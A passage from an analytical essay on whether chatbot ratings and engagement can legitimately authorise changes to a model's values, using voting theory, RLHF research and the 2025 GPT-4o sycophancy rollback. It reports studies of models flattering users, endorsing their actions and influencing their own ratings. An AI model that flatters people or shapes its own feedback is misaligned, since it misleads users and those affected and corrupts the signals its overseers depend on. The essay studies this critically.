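The second premise is that ratings have the same authority over users who disagree as a town's vote has over its residents. When a town votes to close a street to cars, the closure applies to drivers who voted against it and to those who didn't vote, even though they never agreed to it.

Philosophers distinguish theoretical from practical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* explains. An expert such as a doctor has theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something but leaves them free to ignore it. Most theorists think that a legitimate government has practical authority, which gives people a reason to act on a decision whatever its merits. If a town closes a road, on this view, drivers should go round because the town decided, even if they think it decided badly. On the democratic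 account, an assembly has practical authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal in making the law.

The premise is true only if ratings have practical authority. If the test results for HH only gave OpenAI a reason to believe that people liked it, OpenAI still had to decide what to do. Users who disliked HH would then have no reason to accept its decision, apart from OpenAI's right to run its own product.

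### What makes a vote binding

Votes that bind the losing side usually have four features. The voters know what question they are answering. A rule determines who may vote. Voters have equal standing, normally one vote each. The organizers fix the counting rule before anyone sees the result.

Users who rate a model's replies aren't all answering the same question. One judges an answer about a rash, another a wedding speech, and a third a spreadsheet formula. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the candidates in an election are few and fixed, and that theorists often assume every voter can rank them all. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's judgements of replies, each person sees a tiny sample of an unlimited range of replies. An A/B test comes closer to asking everyone the same question, since it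 compares two whole versions of a model, but the people in it don't know that they are choosing between them.

No one has also defined the electorate, which could be everyone with an account, only subscribers, only adults, or only the users the developer happened to include in a test. Unless the developer caps the number of ratings per person, someone who rates fifty replies a day counts fifty times as much as someone who rates one.

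No published counting rule stated how well HH had to do in its A/B test for OpenAI to release it. OpenAI later wrote that when it had both the favourable results and the testers' doubts, it "then had a decision to make", whereas the official who counts the votes in a referendum has no such decision to make.

Real elections also fall short of this standard. Many voters know little about the question, and some electoral systems give a vote in one district more influence than a vote in another. But people treat serious defects of this kind as reasons to doubt an election's authority, and ratings have all of them at once, which weakens the argument that ratings are just a rougher kind of election. The users also had no way of knowing that a decision was under way, so they could not campaign, persuade one another or make sure they took part.

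### Three roles for a rater

Developers can legitimately use human judgements in training without treating them as votes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the paid annotators who provide these judgements.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and used agreement with their own judgements as one test when hiring annotators. Designers can overrule an annotator in this role whenever they disagree, because the annotator's job is to predict what the designers would have said.

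In the evidence role, annotators help designers learn a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, or what a community believes, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, but they are not disobeying anyone. Coyne puts a 2022 Anthropic project in this category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

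In the authority role, annotators decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator has no such authority, so Coyne suggests that the annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the designers must probably also consent to their authority. Designers can do this much as a government creates an independent agency and then leaves it alone.

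Some of these roles conflict. Coyne calls mixing authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", since annotators cannot speak for the public if the designers select them for agreement and override them when they differ. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because they have different standards, except when the designers themselves want to follow the evidence, for example when they want the model to avoid whatever the community finds offensive. Authority and evidence can go together, as in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

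Users differ from annotators in two ways that support the view that aggregate feedback authorizes changes to a model's values. Users have to live with the model, so they have a stronger claim to a say in it than a contractor who may never use it. They are also more independent, because the developer does not train them to share its judgements or fire them for disagreeing.

But users who rate are not a random or representative sample, because they decide reply by reply whether to rate. They also have no instructions, and Coyne thinks the wording of a task affects which role an annotator takes on. Asking "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" invites someone to exercise authority. A thumbs-up icon comes with no such question, so one user may click it to mean that the code ran, another that the tone was kind, and another that ChatGPT should always answer like this.

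The designers have not consented to be bound by the ratings either. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good is sensible, but a company that can overrule its users' verdict is not bound by it. OpenAI's practice makes sense if it wants to please its users and consults ratings as evidence of how to do so. If it also claimed that the ratings had authority, it would be combining authority with extension, which Coyne rules out.

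Coyne thinks the right role for annotators depends on the question. For style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, he favours leaving the decision to the designers, who own the product. He thinks annotators should supply evidence about medical dosages, and a representative body should have authority over how a model handles political controversy. Sycophancy raises all three kinds of question. Its gushing tone is a matter of style, but whether a business plan is sound is partly a factual question, which no majority can settle. A collective decision would make most sense for how gently a model should deliver bad news, since people can reasonably disagree about that.

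### Who presses the button

When users choose whether to rate, the ratings can favour what only a minority prefers. Suppose most of a chatbot's users prefer candid replies, but those who like flattery are more likely to rate. Even if each person who rates does so only once, in favour of the kind of reply they prefer, flattery could come out ahead.

| Preference | Users | Share who rate | Ratings |
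|---|---|---|---|
| Candid replies | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Flattering replies | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 |

Only 40 per cent of the users prefer flattery, but it gets 8 of the 11 ratings, or 73 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of users prefers flattery and they are *k* times as likely to rate as everyone else, flattery's share of the ratings is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). A group of 40 per cent gives a majority of the ratings once its members are more than one and a half times as likely to rate. If they are four times as likely, as in the table, any group larger than 20 per cent gives a majority.

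More users would not help. With 100 million users and the same habits, flattery would still win with 73 per cent of the ratings (800,000 to 300,000). The larger count would only make the company more confident in a misleading figure.

The defender can reply that elections have the same problem. In many countries older people vote more than younger people, and neither that gap nor low turnout by itself invalidates the result. But the authorities announce an election, so someone who stays home has knowingly passed up a chance to take part. A user who closes the window without rating has not knowingly passed up anything, so a developer cannot hold that silence against them.

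In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), who work at Cisco, tried to measure how misleading such ratings can be. They note that users often rate fewer than a few per cent of interactions, usually because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. They took a public collection of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics and experiences than others. The plain average of the simulated ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. In a live system they had described in an earlier filing, quality was 34 per cent according to the ratings and 83 per cent according to their corrected estimate.

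That system looked worse than it was because dissatisfied people rated it more often. In the invented example, satisfied people rate more often, which makes flattery look more popular than it is. A company that sees only the ratings may not know which way they are skewed.

It could correct the table if it knew how often each group rates. Dividing 3 by 0.005 and 8 by 0.02 recovers the 600 and the 400. But it doesn't know which silent users prefer candour. Morandi and Viswanathan had the same problem. Their best method came within 4 to 13 points of the true quality, but only because they gave it rough figures for how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups. Without those figures, their other methods missed by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and willingness to rate fitted the data equally well.

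Even perfectly corrected ratings would be more like an opinion poll than an election. The corrected figure would be the analysts' estimate of what silent users think, which is useful evidence but would not bind those users, because they did not vote.

### The voting rule inside the training method

Even if every user took part, the developer would still need a rule for combining their judgements when they disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard way of training a reward model on comparisons already uses one, called Borda count. It ranks each reply by its average chance of being preferred when compared with another available reply.

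The proof depends on the formula that turns the gap between two replies' scores into the chance that a person picks one over the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the replies that win more often must end up with higher scores. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

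The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two options, but may not when there are three or more. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red beats green in all five rankings and blue in two, for a total of 7 wins. Blue has 6 wins and green has 2, so red comes first, although three of the five people like blue best.

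That result is defensible because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours widely acceptable options over divisive ones, though critics complain that it favours bland ones. A town might reasonably choose such a rule.

However, the winner also depends on which options are on the list, even if nobody changes their mind. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. If someone instead adds a slightly worse copy of blue, which all five people rank just below the original, blue gets 11 wins to red's 9.

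This matters for chatbots because the model itself writes the replies that people compare, and it often produces many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda. If two of blue's supporters falsely rank green above red, red falls to 5 wins and blue comes first with 6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that remove this incentive, such as following the preferences of a participant picked at random. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a worry when there are so many options. A ChatGPT user who doesn't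 know how the ratings count can hardly rate strategically, though an organized campaign might manage it.

Halpern and colleagues describe proofs of a more basic failure in realistic reward models, which can score one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because the same parameters produce all of a model's scores, so it cannot score each reply separately. No standard voting rule goes against a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training algorithm that goes against unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method.

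Some theoretical results favor current methods more. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that training respects majorities if a single person judges each comparison. That resembles ordinary use, where two people rarely see the same pair of replies. But one judgement per pair doesn't show how many users would prefer each reply. The same paper cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that, as the number of annotators grows, the probability of a cycle in their preferences approaches 1. In a cycle, most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No single ranking that a reward model could learn would then satisfy every majority.

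These proofs concern comparisons, such as the side-by-side votes that OpenAI and Google collect. Thumbs ratings may work differently. If a developer trains a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up, the score approximates the share of raters who would approve of a reply. This is closer to approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Unlike a Borda count, the score doesn't depend on which other replies a reply is compared with, but the participation problem remains.

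So the training method determines the voting rule. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show how an engineer can switch between several classical voting rules by changing the loss function, the formula that measures a reward model's errors during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every method of learning from preferences implies some collective decision rule.

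Rejecting ratings because their voting rule is imperfect would be unfair, since every democracy uses a flawed rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options from individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, a 2023 paper, applies his theorem to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding that public input is hopeless, because the properties that matter in a voting rule depend on the decision. But citizens of a democracy can find out what the rule is and have some means of changing it. ChatGPT's users have not been told how their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count, and the developer can change the method between updates.

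### People who lose or never take part

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with an invented college-admissions chatbot. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. As a result, the chatbot becomes slightly more convenient for most customers, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

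Suppose including the information inconveniences each of 80 richer students by 1 point and benefits each of 20 poorer students by 10 points. The net gain is 120 points, but the information loses by 80 votes to 20. A referendum would give the same result, because its votes don't measure how much people care either. But the poorer students would at least know that a referendum was taking place, and they could try to persuade the others. The chatbot's customers answer separately, and most may never consider that someone depends on the grants.

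*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that training on pooled preferences doesn't guarantee that a model serves users well, even on average. The standard method treats everyone's comparisons as if they came from one "mythical user", who may resemble nobody. The paper measures the possible damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a model could have achieved to the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get on average half the satisfaction they could have had.

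If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2, where β measures how consistently people pick the reply they prefer. As β rises, it becomes harder to tell from their choices how strongly they feel. The standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they usually do. Typical results may be much better than these worst cases. Halpern and colleagues add that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal far more about how preferences differ across a population.

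Some people affected by a value change never use the chatbot. According to OpenAI, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If it tells the man who asked whether he was right in a quarrel with his sister that she treated him terribly, he may tap thumbs-up and stop answering her calls. If she doesn't use ChatGPT, she can't rate that answer, and even a perfectly counted vote of all its users would leave her out.

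Elections also affect people who cannot vote, including children and foreigners. Democracies partly deal with this by limiting what a majority may do. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how a developer could impose a similar limit in training, by maximizing average welfare while capping the harm to any individual or group. But the developer would need to know what the affected people want, and somebody would have to set the cap.

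*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) raises a related difficulty, using a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule for combining preferences can follow every unanimous preference and also give at least two people each the final say over some private matter of their own, whatever everyone's preferences happen to be. If people have a right not to be misled for their own comfort, a developer therefore has to protect it by keeping some questions out of the count, rather than relying on a better way of counting.

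Other disagreements need no collective decision. OpenAI already lets people give ChatGPT standing instructions about how to behave, and in its first statement on GPT-4o it promised a choice of several default personalities. Someone who wants a warm tone and someone who wants a dry one can then each get what they want. This works well for tone, but the man's sister is no better off if he picked the agreeable personality himself.

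### When the testers and the public disagree

If aggregate feedback can authorize a change, either HH's favourable test results or the hostile public reaction after its launch should have represented users more legitimately than the other.

The test group was probably the better sample. A properly run A/B test is as likely to include users who rarely give feedback as those who often do, and return rates cover everyone in the test, whether or not they rate anything. Of all the signals OpenAI had, the daily return rate therefore came closest to meeting Coyne's condition of a random sample. But it was also the signal least like a vote, since people were only opening an app.

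The critics were a poor sample but better informed. They had noticed the change, could describe it and deliberately objected to it. Some were not speaking as users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported growing concern among AI experts and former executives as well. An expert's warning can be excellent evidence, but it does not represent anyone else's preferences.

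If both signals are evidence, they don't conflict. The test suggested that many people enjoyed the replies, and the complaints showed that some replies were harmful or absurd. One authentic example of a chatbot encouraging a dangerous decision reveals a fault even if a million other users are happy, so OpenAI was right to act on the complaints without first checking that most users shared them.

If both signals are votes, however, the withdrawal is hard to explain. OpenAI would have overruled a random sample because a self-selected group objected. Nobody counted the people who were content with the update and said nothing that weekend, which weakens the defense that the launch made the issue public and a better-informed vote replaced the earlier one.

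### The argument from numbers

The best argument for ratings is that so many different people give them. If only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated a reply, that would be 5 million people a week, far more than any panel of annotators or the public-input exercises that some AI developers have run. They would write in many languages and bring problems from their own lives that no researcher would think to put in a questionnaire. A small panel chosen by the company could easily share the company's outlook. A defender can fairly ask why a few hundred selected people should count for more than millions of users.

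Random selection matters more than sample size when estimating what a population wants. A random sample of 1,000 people normally gets within about 3 percentage points of the true figure. The ratings in the invented example are off by 33 points, even with 100 million users.

Another possible advantage of large numbers is accuracy. Coyne mentions the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, which shows how a crowd can be right more often than its members. If each of 1,001 people has a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. Adding people helps only if they tend to be right, and many people may err in the same direction when they rate flattering answers.

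Ratings can reveal failures that a random panel would miss. A panel of 1,000 may include nobody who speaks Icelandic or has a particular rare disease, while among millions of ratings, a cluster of thumbs-downs from such users can alert a developer to a problem. This is a strong reason to collect ratings and take them seriously, but as with an expert's advice, the developer still has to decide what to change.

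## What ratings and engagement show about what users want

Coyne accepts that a developer can use ratings as evidence, but the developer still has to know what they are evidence of. The third premise is that ratings show what users want. That is easy to believe when someone rates a translation or a recipe, but harder when the ratings lead to a change in the model's values.

### Liking a reply and endorsing a change

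A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply when they read it. It doesn't show that they prefer the model's general conduct, which is an opinion people form over many conversations, perhaps after trying a rival model. Nor does it show that they endorse a change to the model's values. Endorsing a change means approving of it after understanding roughly how the model will behave differently and what the downsides may be. A developer needs evidence of endorsement to show that users want a value change.

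Ratings can differ from what users want, as an invented example shows. Suppose an update makes a chatbot more agreeable, and each user has ten conversations with it a month. In each of nine conversations, the extra warmth is worth 1 point to the user. In the tenth, the chatbot praises a bad plan, and the user loses 20 points by acting on it. The user likes all ten replies because nobody yet knows the plan is bad. The update therefore gets perfect ratings but leaves each user 11 points worse off every month. If users understood this, they might all reject it.

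The users in the example rate carefully, and the developer counts every rating correctly. If each user lost only 5 points from the bad plan, they would gain 4 points overall and could sensibly endorse the update. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from them which case it is in.

To endorse an update, a user would also have to accept how the model treats other people. The man who quarrelled with his sister may enjoy hearing that he was right. A model updated to say such things would tell his sister she was right, if she asked, and tell his boss that a foolish reorganization was brilliant. He may not want a model that does this for everyone, but he can rate only his own conversations.

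A defender can answer that people usually like what they would endorse and that such examples are rare, but how rare they are depends on what people actually reward.

### What people reward in a single reply

Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which reply the crowdworker had chosen. It was correct for 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, roughly as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

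Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply a crowdworker chose, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, to pick the best of many candidate replies. When they added a passage in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, the same reward model picked more truthful replies. The crowdworkers' judgements apparently contained information about truthfulness that the reward model's scores did not fully reflect without an explicit request.

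Unlike those crowdworkers, who were doing a job, users ask about their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so "49% more often than humans". The figures show that this is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. Their 2025 preprint of the same title lists the rates for general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39.1 per cent of cases, and the models in 77.2 to 94.3 per cent, averaging about 87. The gap is therefore about 48 points, and the models endorsed people's actions more than twice as often as human advisers did.

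These rates cover only replies that took a clear side, and most replies from both people and models did not. The human advisers were also mostly Reddit users whose answers got the most votes, so they may have been blunter than a friend would be. A second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had found the poster at fault, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

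The fact that models often agree with users does not show that users want them to. Cheng and colleagues tested whether users do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

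Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also had more trust in the supportive model's competence and integrity, and in the live chats they said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. But on a seven-point scale, the support raised their ratings of how right they were in the dispute by 1.04 to 2.04 points and lowered their willingness to apologize or make amends by 0.49 to 1.45 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

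If these had been two candidate versions in an A/B test, the supportive one would probably have won. But participants gave their ratings before the researchers explained that the model had been set up to take a side. Participants mentioned the model's objectivity in 7 per cent of comments on the supportive model and 8 per cent of comments on the critical one, according to the preprint's analysis of what they wrote about the live chats. This is weak evidence because so few people raised the subject, but it suggests that some people who liked the supportive model thought it was impartial. Cheng and colleagues think preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, but leave that for later research. An experiment that explained the model's behaviour and then asked for a second rating would come much closer to measuring endorsement.

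The experiments also don't show how much people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. The critical model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few friends would do. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as support.

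### Opinions about a model's conduct

Public discussion gives some idea of what people think of a model after long use. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They used a dictionary of emotional words to estimate how people felt. By this estimate, 9.96 per cent of the discussion was positive about sycophantic behaviour and 9.46 per cent was negative.

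The people who valued it and the people who objected were both minorities. The difference between the two figures means little, because counting words can misidentify what an emotion is about, and Reddit users who discuss flattery are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who valued the chatbot's affirmation included people recovering from trauma, people with low self-esteem and people with little support. Some said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. Other users complained that the chatbot agreed with weak business ideas or fed their anxiety about illness.

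One poster was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it, then lost all motivation on realizing that the chatbot was flattering them. This person would probably have sincerely given the early replies good ratings. Their later judgement was about the chatbot's conduct as a whole, and ratings from the earlier months would not have predicted it.

About 8 per cent of the discussion was about custom instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. A user who writes such an instruction has taken some trouble to state a preference about how the model behaves in general.

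These posts also suggest that what people want depends on the occasion. Someone may want comfort after a bereavement one day and hard questions about a business plan the next. A score averaged over both conversations may move the model towards a manner that suits only one of them.

### Whether there is a settled preference to measure

A rating may not express any preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to the data that developers use to train models. Survey researchers have found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and may answer differently when the wording changes.

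Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Both public datasets use 100-point scales. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

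The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to an identical reply. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. They had selected only inconsistent ratings, so this does not mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. When PluriHarms participants rated equivalent requests, their scores were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time.

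In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as less harmful by about 13 points on average, so a large sample would not average out the inconsistency. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

An annotator has to answer every question, while a chatbot user who chooses to click a thumb probably has some reaction to express. But that reaction may still depend on circumstances that have little to do with the reply. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. The texts were the same, but participants who believed a person had written them rated their quality about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale.

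A developer learns something from even a weak preference, such as when someone picks reply A over reply B three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and accept that training on such choices can be reasonable. But a user's endorsement of a lasting change should be more stable than that. If a user approves of a change on Monday and rejects it on Friday because the question was worded differently, it would be odd to cite Monday's answer as what that user wants. A developer could check for stability by describing the same change to the same people twice, some time apart and in different words.

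### What engagement leaves out

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A company that treats engagement as satisfaction relies on revealed preferences. It assumes that if people use a product more, they want more of it.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that treats engagement as evidence of what users want to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host means well in either case, but wrongly assumes that people choose only what they want.

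Their mathematical model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos as having two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self compares the value of staying with the value of doing something else, and its preferences count in the model as what the person really wants. The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self doesn't want to continue.

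Let *n* be the average number of items the reflective self wants in a session, and *m* the average number the impulsive self adds afterwards. Wanted items have an average value of *v*, added items have no value, and every item takes up time worth *W*. The average session then lasts *n* + *m* items, and its average benefit to the user is *n*(*v* − *W*) − *mW*. The table uses invented figures, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

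| Version | Wanted items | Added items | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Both new versions lengthen the average session from 5 items to 9. An A/B test of session length would show no difference between them, even though one nearly doubles the benefit to users and the other, the compulsive version, removes most of it. If the compulsive version added 6 items instead of 4, the benefit would fall to −1. The reflective self would foresee this and stay away, so engagement would rise steadily and then collapse.

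According to Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can be a good sign when impulse plays no part. But some content is both more compulsive and more valuable, and its engagement and benefit rise together only up to a point. A company that sees only how long people stay cannot tell when it has passed that point.

A chatbot is less like a bowl of chips than a video feed is, because the user has to type something to continue. The measure that mattered at OpenAI was also the rate at which people came back, which gives the defender some support. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so someone who returns must expect the visit to be worthwhile. But people may still return after a change that leaves them worse off. In the table, users of the compulsive version gain only 1 point, down from 5, and would still return. A rise in the return rate, such as HH produced, is better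 evidence of an improvement, because it suggests that the new version attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away that day.

However, the model also assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they benefit, which flattery makes difficult. A man who mistakes bad advice about his sister for good advice will overestimate how much he benefits from the chatbot and may return for more. The participants who trusted the supportive model more and said they were more likely to use it again seem to have made the same mistake.

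### Comparing what people do with what they say

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how far revealed and stated preferences differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten posts in the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each post whether the person wanted to see others like it.

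Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. When asked, participants rated its posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political posts it selected were also much angrier. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people said they wanted overall, but a poor guide for politics, where provocation holds attention. Flattery might be a similar exception for chatbots, and a good overall score would hide it.

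Some forms of engagement reflect users' values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held, such as tradition or concern for nature, with the values expressed in the posts they saw. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that X's algorithm promoted ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. People also underestimated this mismatch, so even those who were content with their feeds had not knowingly approved of it.

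The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the correlations for posts they replied to were close to zero, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Although only 149 participants supplied this part of the data, it gives some reason to trust explicit ratings more than engagement signals, since a thumbs-up resembles a like more than a reply. By the same reasoning, a conversation with a chatbot may be long because the user is disagreeing with it.

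Many economists would object to giving so much weight to what people say. People have more reason to take their choices seriously than their survey answers, because choices have consequences for them. Survey respondents may also say what they think the researcher wants to hear or what makes them look good. On this view, users who say they want candour but keep returning to a flattering chatbot have shown what they really want. The complaints that GPT-5 was cold seem to support this view.

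Stated preferences have faults too, because a feed based on them can be more comfortable for users without being fairer. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked posts by what people said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by people's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

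A choice shows what a person prefers only among the options as they understood them. A collector who hangs a copy on her wall, thinking it is the original, has not shown that she prefers copies. Likewise, someone who returns to a chatbot that flatters them, believing it to be impartial, has not shown that they prefer flattery.

The objection also makes it harder to rely on thumbs ratings. A thumbs-up is also a user's statement about a reply, and it takes even less effort than answering a survey. If behaviour is better evidence of what users want than their words are, return rates should count for more than ratings. But if ratings deserve weight because people give them deliberately, then so do deliberate answers to clearer questions about how a model should behave.

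Developers can use both survey answers and engagement data. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven content platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict people's survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. But engagement still dominates the rankings because survey answers are much scarcer than engagement data.

### What ratings measure well

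Ratings are most reliable when users can see whether a reply succeeded. Someone who asks for a summary in French and gets one in Spanish knows the reply is wrong, and so does someone whose program crashes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, and that much of the comparison data used in training consists of such cases. If thousands of people give a thumbs-down to replies in the wrong language, a developer hardly needs to ask whether they would want the problem fixed.

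Matters of taste are less clear. Users can see that a reply is long or jokey, so their ratings are good evidence of whether they liked that reply. But users may disagree with one another, or want jokes only on some occasions. A developer can learn from the ratings how many people liked the model's current style, which is useful if the developer remembers that most of them never saw an alternative.

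Ratings are least reliable when users cannot yet see what is wrong with a reply. Someone whose business plan is praised may need a year to find out whether it was any good, but they rate the reply within seconds. The praise also makes a good rating more likely. To find out whether such replies serve users well, a developer needs other evidence. For example, it could have experts assess a sample of the plans or ask the same users months later how the advice turned out.

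## When the model influences the ratings it is trained on

Suppose a model praises an entrepreneur's business plan, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up because it convinced her that the plan is good. The reply has then influenced its own rating. The fourth premise, that ratings are independent of the model being rated, is acceptable only if this seldom happens or doesn't matter.

A rule that the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed for governments helps explain why it matters if a model influences the ratings it is trained on. He held that a legitimate state owes its subjects a justification of its power that they can accept. Under his Critical Theory Principle, their acceptance doesn't count if the state's coercive power produced it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, gives the example of a state that brainwashes people through its own media and then cites their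 support to justify its power, which is circular because the state produced that support.

The principle applies only by analogy, because a chatbot company doesn't coerce anyone into liking its product. But a justification can be circular without coercion. If a developer cites ratings as its authority for a new version of a model, those ratings need to come from people whose judgement the model has not biased in its own favour.

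### How training rewards influence

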